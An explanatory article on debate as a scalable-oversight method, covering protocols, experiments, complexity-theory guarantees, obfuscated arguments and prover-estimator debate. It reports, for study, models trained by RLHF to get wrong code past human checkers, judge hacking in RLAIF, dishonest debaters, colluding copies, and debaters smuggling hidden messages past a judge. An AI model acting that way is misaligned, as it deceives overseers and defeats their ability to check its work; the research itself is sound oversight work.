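# Debate and recursive justification: how a weaker judge can assess the answers of stronger AI systems across tasks, languages and images

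## What is debate between AI systems, and what problem is it for?

Debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a less able or less informed judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides whose answer to accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with an argument from complexity theory and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check alone. Today the debaters are nearly always language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

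The proposal assumes that in debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may or may not be true. If it is, a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because an equally able opponent will expose its lies. The opponent's objections often need defending too. In recursive justification, the debaters can challenge each claim or objection in turn, until the dispute reaches something the judge can check.

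### Work that the grader cannot check

Suppose a strong model has written a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the reader has never studied, and the reader must judge whether it is right. Reading the whole proof is impractical, and spot checks help little because one false lemma anywhere can invalidate it. A long program is hard to check for the same reason, since it may work on every input the reviewer tries and fail on one the reviewer never considered. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the state of the field, gives a less formal example, a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation for a reader who does not understand the science.

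Someone has to judge the work anyway to decide whether to use it, and developers also train models on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a model, whose judgments serve as the reward. Either way, the model being trained learns to produce what the grader approves of. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if graders cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches a model merely to sound truthful.

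This has happened in experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students experienced in Python to judge within ten minutes whether a model's program was correct. The students could write and run their own tests, and in a pilot they wrote about 2.4 simple ones per program. The researchers therefore trained the model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although correctness had barely improved, and the students' error rate in judging them rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the new programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote. The size of the effect may not transfer to other settings, because the students had little time and the models were small, but one would expect an effect in the same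 direction wherever the checks are less thorough than the work requires.

A model used as a grader has the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without an opposing debater, the reward kept climbing while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The researchers could see the fall because they had reference answers, which they kept out of the training. A developer without them would have seen only the rising reward. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right is called judge hacking, and it threatens debate too.

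### One question, three procedures

Debate is meant to help the grader by adding a second model as capable as the one under review. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example. The question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, and the two candidate answers are "true" and "false". Two copies of one model have an article on the anatomy that the judge doesn't have.

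The debater arguing "true" opens by quoting the article's statement that the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct unite to form the common bile duct. It concludes that the cystic duct is a constituent part of the common bile duct, and so the same as it. The debater arguing "false", without having seen that opening, quotes the same sentence to argue that two structures which merge into a third are distinct from it. In the second round, the instructions tell each debater to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and the natural target here is the step from "part of" to "same as". In the third round, each debater answers the other's criticisms. The judge then chooses an answer, having read only the arguments and the quotations, which software checks against the article. To choose correctly, the judge has to see which side's inference from the shared sentence fails, which takes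 no knowledge of anatomy.

In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, but no opponent replies. If the consultant defended "true", the judge would read that the article describes one duct as part of the other, and would have to notice without help that this does not settle the question. Judges sometimes do catch a weak argument without help. In a consultancy that Kenton and colleagues print in full, the consultant claimed that a program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the program, the player and a source. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and said that records from the period are hard to find. The judge ruled against it. However, that judge was the same model as the consultant, and already knew enough to find the claim odd.

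Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, and in their experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair in one respect, because the judge can't infer anything from which answer the consultant favours. It also makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues concede. In a milder variant, open consultancy, the model defends the answer it believes. This is close to everyday use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. People who start out unsure are poorly placed to make that decision. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with language models, people with low confidence found true and false claims equally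 persuasive.

In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers but no arguments, and picks one. This measures what the judge already knew or could work out alone. Without this baseline, a protocol that makes judges less accurate can look good. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had judges answer before and after reading a debate. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after, though the fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison with consultancy isolates what the opponent adds, and the comparison with direct question answering shows whether reading the arguments helped the judge at all. Debate can do better than consultancy and still be no better than direct question answering.

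### Choices within the protocol

"Debate" refers to many procedures, which differ most in who decides what each side defends. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments use assigned-position debate, in which the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, defends this approach because a model may not pick the side its evidence best supports. Bowman compares the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. The drawback is that one debater must argue for a falsehood, which developers have trained current models not to do. Carro and colleagues had to tell their debaters to keep to a line of argument because they feared that both would otherwise drift towards the true answer in different words.

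Two main kinds of debate let models keep their own views. In belief-consistent debate, each model defends only the answer it gave itself, so debates occur only where models disagree. In proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and a second assesses or attacks it before the judge rules. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic is free to agree. The other common proposer-critic design always rewards the critic for a rejection. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the critic's reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the solver's reward.

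Debaters can take turns simultaneously, each writing before it sees the other's latest statement, or sequentially. Irving and colleagues worried that sequential turns might favour one speaker, and noted that simultaneous turns are symmetric but may be harder to learn. Later evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues avoid sequential turns because earlier work found a bias towards the second speaker, but Kenton and colleagues tried both formats in 2024 and saw no significant difference.

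The number of rounds is usually fixed, often at three, with a word limit so that neither side wins by length. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to stop. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. One more round is worth the 0.05 penalty if it raises *p* from 80% to 90%, which adds about 0.17 to the first term, but not if it raises *p* only to 82%, which adds less than 0.04.

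Judges may also ask questions between rounds, as in the interactive debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). These questions are the judge's main defence in consultancy, but in debate the opponent already probes the other side's arguments. Khan and colleagues did not find that questions made debate judges more accurate, and neither did Elasky and colleagues in preliminary runs.

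| Study | Positions | Turns | Length | Judge's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (proposal) | Own, may coincide | Alternating | Up to a set limit | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Assigned | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | Judge decides | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Assigned | Simultaneous | Three rounds | In one variant |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned; one side's own choice in a variant | Simultaneous; sequential in a variant | Three rounds; one in a variant | No |
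| Elasky and colleagues | Own; critic may agree | Answer first, then simultaneous speeches | Two rounds of speeches | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Solver's own; critic paid for rejection | Sequential | One critique, sometimes a rebuttal | No |

In a different technique, called "multi-agent debate", several models discuss a question and settle it by agreement or majority vote, aiming to reach a better answer as a group. The models don't have to convince a weaker judge, so results from this technique provide little evidence about oversight.

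### Hidden evidence and lesser ability

Experiments also differ in why the judge is weaker than the debaters. In an information gap, as in the bile duct debate, the debaters can see evidence, such as a passage or an image, that the judge cannot. In a capability gap, as with the long proof, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is less able to work out the answer.

Researchers studied the information gap first because in 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything one could debate. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested replacing a debater that "thinks better" than the judge with one that "knows more". Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Debaters read the whole story and could quote at most 250 characters of it per turn. Now that models are stronger, researchers can study the capability gap directly. In one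 pairing that Elasky and colleagues use, the debater and judge see the same abstract puzzles, but the debater alone solves 62.5% of them and the judge alone 12.5%.

Debate's success with judges who lack information may not carry over to judges who lack ability, for several reasons. A judge who has not read the story starts out close to guessing. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%, so almost any genuine evidence would help. A judge who sees everything may start at 85%, like the one above, and then has more to lose from a clever falsehood. Elasky and colleagues argue that part of the gain with hidden texts may come from showing the judge the right passage rather than from better checking, because debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage. Software can also confirm that a quotation appears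 in a story, but no comparable tool can verify a step of reasoning. Finally, the judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked the text but were otherwise as capable as the debaters, so they could follow whatever the debaters told them, which a less able judge may be unable to do.

The reverse inference is no safer, because a debate that doesn't help a judge who can see all the evidence might still be very useful to one who can't. Future systems will probably differ from their supervisors in both ways at once.

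### Arguments about arguments

Neither gap closes if the judge has to trust a debater on the decisive step. The proposed solution is recursive justification, which takes two forms.

One method is to split a claim into sub-claims. Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also state how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure, 95, her total implies that there are 75 in the upper half. There are actually 73, so the other debater, Bob, points to that half. Alice must then divide it again, and at least one of her new counts will be false. After about ten halvings, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some additions and this one easy check, rather than count all the primes. If Alice had said 168 at the start,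 she could have given correct counts throughout, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

The other form is to criticise a critique. When a traveller asks where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, so the debate should end when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, not as soon as the judge feels sure. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons that line loses, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii.

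In a debate about the long proof, Alice might say that the *first* mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and Bob might answer that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one inference small enough for the judge to check, so the judge does not have to read most of the proof. Alice cannot keep rejecting one statement after another, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, because the last inference may contain words the judge does not understand, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

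Bowman wants a stricter rule, at least for now, under which the judge settles on an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument for it. Bowman accepts that this excludes questions whose simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge. The 2018 proposal aims at precisely those questions, so much of it depends on whether recursion works. Experiments with language models have so far allowed little recursion, usually running only two or three short rounds. Judges did just as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's first statement.

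## Why might the truthful side have the advantage?

Debate is hoped to favor the truthful side because a debater with a false answer has to defend every part of the case, as Alice did with her false count of primes, while the opponent can win by refuting any one part. Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on this asymmetry. The premise could easily fail, because a one-sentence false claim may take a page of background to refute, and a judge who already believes the claim may not follow the refutation.

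The proposal also depends on honesty being the best strategy for both sides, and on training leading the debaters to that strategy and keeping them there. Theorists have proved a good deal about the best strategies but much less about training.

### From one witness to a whole debate

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time even if finding it takes far longer. One example is whether a hundred exams can fit into one week without a clash, because a finished timetable is quick to check. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can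 answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns, because a program can go through the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems it can decide under each kind of supervision. A judge that works alone can decide any problem in P. If a single model supplies a witness for the judge to check, the judge can decide any problem in NP. With two debaters that play optimally for a polynomial number of turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE.

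The extra power comes from the words "for every". Let *x* and *y* each be 0 or 1, and take the statement "for every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* and *y* differ". No single value of *y* proves it, because the right *y* depends on *x*. In a debate, Alice defends the statement and Bob attacks it. The statement must hold for every *x*, so Bob gets to choose one, say 1. Alice answers with *y* = 0, and the judge sees that the two digits differ. If Bob had chosen 0, Alice would have answered 1.

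Reversing the order gives "there is a *y* such that for every *x*, *x* and *y* differ". This is false, and Alice must now choose *y* first. If she says 0, Bob says 0, and if she says 1, Bob says 1. In both versions, the debater who is right can answer whichever digit the opponent picks, and the judge only has to compare two digits.

A formula with 100 alternating variables has about 10³⁰ possible settings, but a debate about it has only 100 moves, after which the judge evaluates the formula once. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such a formula, so the theorem follows. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell who is winning halfway through a game, but can watch two perfect players finish it and count the score.

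### The cost of finding the honest reply

Judging those 100 moves takes little computation, but choosing them well can take far more. To pick a good first value, Alice must know that she can still win whatever Bob does later, and no known general method does much better than searching an exponentially growing tree of continuations. The 2018 theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computation, so they can always complete this search. Real models have limits, and an honest debater who cannot complete the search may lose to a liar. Irving and colleagues offer their result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that no physical machine is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems efficiently, and that an AI system's advantage over people will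 come mostly from what it has learned about the world.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, get an affordable guarantee by covering fewer problems. They consider tasks that someone could carry out in a feasible number of steps, *T*, where some steps call for a human judgement. One of their examples is checking a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions and only a person can say whether a passage means what it should. The simplest version of their protocol, which assumes that everyone would give the same judgement, has three stages:

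1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down the result of every step, ending with her answer.
2. Bob carries out the task too. He names one step that he says Alice got wrong, along with the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only that step and those earlier results, and consults a person if the step calls for a human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

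This setup makes precise the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice's answer is correct, she can write down a true record, and Bob has no error to name. If her answer is wrong, at least one step in her record must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. Even unlimited computing power would not help either debater lie successfully. For a task that takes *T* operations, the honest debater needs only slightly more, about *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

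The protocol relies on cross-examination. Here, that means the judge may skip most of the record and the parties may question separate copies of a debater, which cannot coordinate their answers. Without cross-examination, the debaters can still narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving it, as with the prime numbers, but the judge has to read more.

During training, the debaters use their own predictions of what people would say, and only the judge consults people. Once the models are in use, nobody consults people, and the user accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

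### When people disagree

Many judgements have no single human answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, where the instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Reasonable people will differ about some of the studies, so Alice states what share of people would call a given study flawed, say three quarters. A random draw with those odds then decides whether the debate treats the study as flawed, and both debaters contribute to the random number so that neither can rig it. If Bob thinks the stated share is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge polls people to check whether the share is close to three quarters.

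With this protocol, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when she is right. If she is wrong, an honest Bob limits her probability of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised a close variant of the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The guarantee depends on a number *K*, which limits how far the final result can move when the probabilities of individual human answers shift slightly. An average over a population's answers barely moves, but a single person can flip whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, so no one could estimate that reliably from noisy answers anyway. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the judge still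 has to collect about 20 million human answers to settle one objection, because the verdict can depend on whether Alice's figure is off by a sixth of a percentage point. A finer analysis might reduce that number.

Two further assumptions matter more in practice. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and people must be able to check the entire record, given enough time. The second assumption excludes any answer that a model reaches through reasoning it cannot write out in steps people can assess. It also excludes obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither the judge nor the honest debater can feasibly locate.

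### How little the judge has to read

In the cross-examination protocol, the judge reads a tiny part of a very long record. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reading a judge needs to do, using a quantity called debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no problem, this is the fewest bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict under the best possible protocol.

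Suppose the problem is to find the output of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, Bob needs log₂(*s*) bits to name one. The judge reads those bits and the values of the gate and its two inputs, a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, log₂(*s*) is just under 40, so the judge reads about 43 bits, roughly the amount needed to store five letters of plain text. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to the total.

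The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out every step of the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob names a step that is wrong. A polynomial-time judge takes a polynomial number of steps, so naming one takes a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. The 2026 paper proves that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a cheat sheet of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

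No protocol can do much better. If a judge reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, there are only about a million places the judge might look. So if every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge needs about 20 bits, and letting the judge choose at random saves at most three. The figure of 20 is a minimum, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote it for million-bit questions however hard the problem is. If the judge's computation takes *n*³ gates, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

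A count of bits leaves out how hard each bit is to judge. Anyone can check an AND gate, but an expert may need an afternoon to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, which is also a single bit. The count also leaves out the debaters' work. For a circuit, they only have to evaluate the gates, but for PSPACE in general the theorem again assumes they have unlimited computation. Someone also has to express the question as a circuit that everyone knows, which nobody can do for most questions about policy or medicine. Nor can the debaters use the internal structure of a language model judge in this way. The paper leaves it to experiments to show whether debates between real models need as little reading.

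### A correct verdict with something added

A debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Several sets of true evidence would win, so the debater picks one that points towards maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that neglected maintenance was the cause, a claim nobody examined.

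Holland and colleagues study this in the version of the cross-examination protocol where Alice states what share of people would say yes. She adds a small bias, Δ, to every figure, upwards for one hidden message and downwards for the other. Bob has to tolerate small discrepancies because he too works from samples. As long as Δ stays below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150*K*, Alice's chance of winning stays within roughly a percentage point of what the underlying task would give. The information she leaks grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the hidden message is fully revealed.

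This is slow in the formal model. With *K* = 1, the bias has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after almost six million steps. But as the bridge example suggests, a debater who writes ordinary sentences has much more freedom than one who can only slightly shift a probability, and the theorems don't limit what a debater can convey in sentences.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob object to a steady drift over the last *W* steps. An unbiased Alice still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice whose bias is at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins with probability at most 1/150. Catching a bias of 1/(16*d*) requires *W* = 256, so the judge must audit 256 steps instead of one, and smaller biases still go undetected.

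### Is a second debater necessary?

Long before debate was proposed, complexity theorists had shown that a polynomial-time judge who questions a single untrusted prover can verify any claim in PSPACE. But their method requires a full mathematical description of the computation, so it fails when some steps consult a black box such as human judgement. Debate still works in that case, which is a large part of its appeal to theorists.

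The truthful side's advantage helps only if one of the two debaters plays the honest strategy. Proponents expect the incentive to win to ensure this, since each debater gains by exposing the other. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that we can rely on this, or on the two models being equally capable. If two copies of one model share the goal of getting the judge to accept a falsehood, and that goal outweighs winning, neither will object.

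A single prover cannot replace debate everywhere. If the result depends on every one of a million human answers, a judge has to check them all unless an opponent points out the wrong one. Chen and colleagues therefore focus mainly on robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A false output then requires many wrong answers, and spot checks are likely to find one. If that fraction is 1%, about 180 random checks would miss every wrong answer at most one time in six.

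The prover could still cheat by fitting each answer to the questions that came before. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the judge control the machine that runs the prover. The prover first works out a complete record of the computation. The judge saves the prover's state, asks for one piece of the record, restores the saved state and asks for another. After each restoration the prover has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the record in advance. The judge then compares a random sample of the claimed human answers with real ones. A false output passes with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the procedure lowers this probability as far as the judge likes.

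Guan and colleagues tested the method with a small image classifier in place of human judgement. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation takes a majority vote over up to 67 million guesses. The judge consulted the classifier about 76 times, regardless of the number of guesses in the vote. But the prover took about 60 times as long as running the largest computations directly, and the judge saved time only when the vote had more than about seven million guesses. A majority vote over many guesses is also an ideal case for the method, because it is robust by design.

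In the contract with the misplaced comma, by contrast, one wrong passage can decide the outcome. A random sample will probably miss that passage, but an honest opponent can point to it. Chen and colleagues reply that human judgement is error-prone, so a conclusion that a few wrong answers could overturn means little. They add that rephrasing a question or asking several people can often add robustness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view within debate and lets Bob win if Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors. A model can also escape the guarantee that rewinding provides if it can leave itself notes somewhere the judge does not restore. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the need for both an opponent and robustness by having whoever supplies the human answers sign them cryptographically, but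 this requires trusting the signer.

### From a winning strategy to a trained model

The proofs about these debates concern the strategies available to the debaters and don't establish whether training will lead models to adopt the honest ones. Irving and colleagues worried that training could fall into a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose when an opponent starts lying again.

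Lechner and colleagues study debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and Bob has two possible replies to Alice's wrong answer, only one of which refutes it. If Bob aims only to limit his worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including never refuting anything, because an opponent with an unbeatable argument would win every round whatever he said. Alice can then settle on a wrong answer and keep winning with it, and on average at least a quarter of her answers are wrong. If Bob instead minimises the losses he could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers falls to 1.5 in total. In another example, however, opposed debaters who follow that rule can still be wrong half the time, while two who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts are wrong at most once. These are small, constructed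 worst cases, so they do not show how often such failures happen with language models.

The theorems also assume an unrealistically reliable judge, since in the basic protocol whatever a person says about a step is correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and a low average error rate offers limited protection because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. Suppose a flawless record has 1,000 steps and the judge would wrongly reject ten of them. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge well can always win by pointing to one of those ten. A majority vote among several judges helps if their mistakes are independent, but not if they share a misconception. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. They do not know whether people are above that threshold.

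Errors by the judge do further harm in training, because the debaters learn from them. Lechner and colleagues prove that if cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can, for some problems, cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels lead to only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. They also give a learning method that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16*kd*, at least when the debaters cooperate.

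## What if every justification needs a further justification?

When the judge cannot check a claim, a debater can support it with other claims, but the judge may be unable to check those either. Recursive debate handles this as it did in the example of counting the primes below 1,000. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, Bob picks the one he disputes, and they repeat this with the disputed sub-claim until they reach one the judge can check. The judge never examines the other sub-claims.

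*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a program. Alice wrote the change and says it works. Bob says one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. Bob disputes the step that calls a library, a collection of ready-made code, because he says the library doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice quotes the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

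### One path through a large tree

All the sub-claims that could come up form a tree, with the original claim at the top and the checkable claims, called leaves, at the bottom. If every claim splits into *q* sub-claims and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, the tree has *q*ᵈ leaves, but a debate passes through only *d* splits. With *q* = 2 and *d* = 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Checking them all at one second each would take the judge about twelve days without a break, while in a debate the judge checks only the one leaf reached after 20 splits.

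A computation with 1,048,576 steps has this shape if the debaters keep halving it, as they did with the primes. The claim that every step is correct splits into one claim about the first 524,288 steps and another about the last 524,288. After Bob's twentieth choice, a single step is left.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats recursive debate as a shortcut for an infeasible process in which debaters write out every argument and counterargument and judges rule on every path. The shortcut gives the same answer only if the debaters look ahead and choose the right path. If one step in 1,048,576 is wrong and Bob picks a half at random each time, he reaches the error about once in a million debates. The 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that Bob has unlimited computation, so he always knows where the error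 is.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in December 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers alone. At first, dishonest debaters could dodge questions or shift the meaning of a word between rounds, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each of these tactics. Dishonest debaters could also often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The researchers found no remedy for this tactic.

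Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but factoring such numbers is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks some number *X* and offers two sub-claims, that it has no factor smaller than *X* and that it has none larger (leaving aside 1 and the number itself). Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one sub-claim is false. To say which, he would have to know roughly where the factors lie, and if Alice keeps splitting the range, he eventually has to know the factors themselves.

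In formal logic, the same trick works for any false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. Her sub-claims are *A* itself and "if *A*, then *F*", which together imply *F*. Logicians count an if-then statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, the second sub-claim is false exactly when *A* is true. So exactly one of the two sub-claims is false, and Bob can't tell which. Alice can split both again with fresh statements of the same kind, which leaves one false claim among four. After 20 levels, one claim in 1,048,576 is false, so a judge who checks one claim at that level will almost certainly find it correct.

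The physics debaters justified their answers more loosely, using sub-claims that were probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After enough of these sub-claims, a debater either is defending something true or has accumulated false claims that are useful for further arguments.

A judge who distrusted long arguments in which every claim has to hold would also distrust many honest arguments. When Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for the physics problems, they had around 30 claims, and less than half of the tree was done. At the leaves they had reached, where the argument stops branching, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

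The judge therefore needs a rule for when Bob says that Alice's long argument contains a mistake but doesn't identify it. If the rule requires Bob to identify the mistake, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, but if it doesn't, Bob can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be wrong.

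It is less clear how often the problem arises. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments. In 2025, Barnes thought it plausible that the general recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the experiments could have done better by relying on independent lines of evidence. The RSA example shows that such arguments exist if factoring is as hard as it seems, but Barnes and Christiano don't expect it to be a problem in a real debate, because a judge could learn to recognise an argument of that kind.

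The 2024 protocol in which Alice writes out a record of every step avoids obfuscation because Bob can check the whole record himself. But Alice then has to produce all million leaves, which recursion was meant to make unnecessary.

### Bob gives odds

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to find something wrong with his numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the protocol in 2025. The 2026 version has three more authors, who found and fixed an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

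1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
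4. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and a rule that everyone accepted in advance turns these results into a verdict on the claim above. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
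6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Bob has given a sub-claim a 60% chance and Alice says this is too low. She splits the sub-claim into parts, and the probabilities Bob gives the parts imply 80% for the whole. On average, Alice gains 0.2 times that round's stake. If she had said 60% was too high, she would have lost the same amount on average. The stakes rise each round.

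Now suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She can come out ahead only through the opening reward, and Bob will usually prevent that with his first estimate because he knows the conclusion is false.

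An honest Alice does better. If Bob starts with a false estimate, he can keep giving false estimates until a human judgement contradicts him, or return to the truth earlier and contradict himself. Either way, Alice can predict the direction of his error and gain from it. Because the stakes rise, this gain outweighs any earlier losses.

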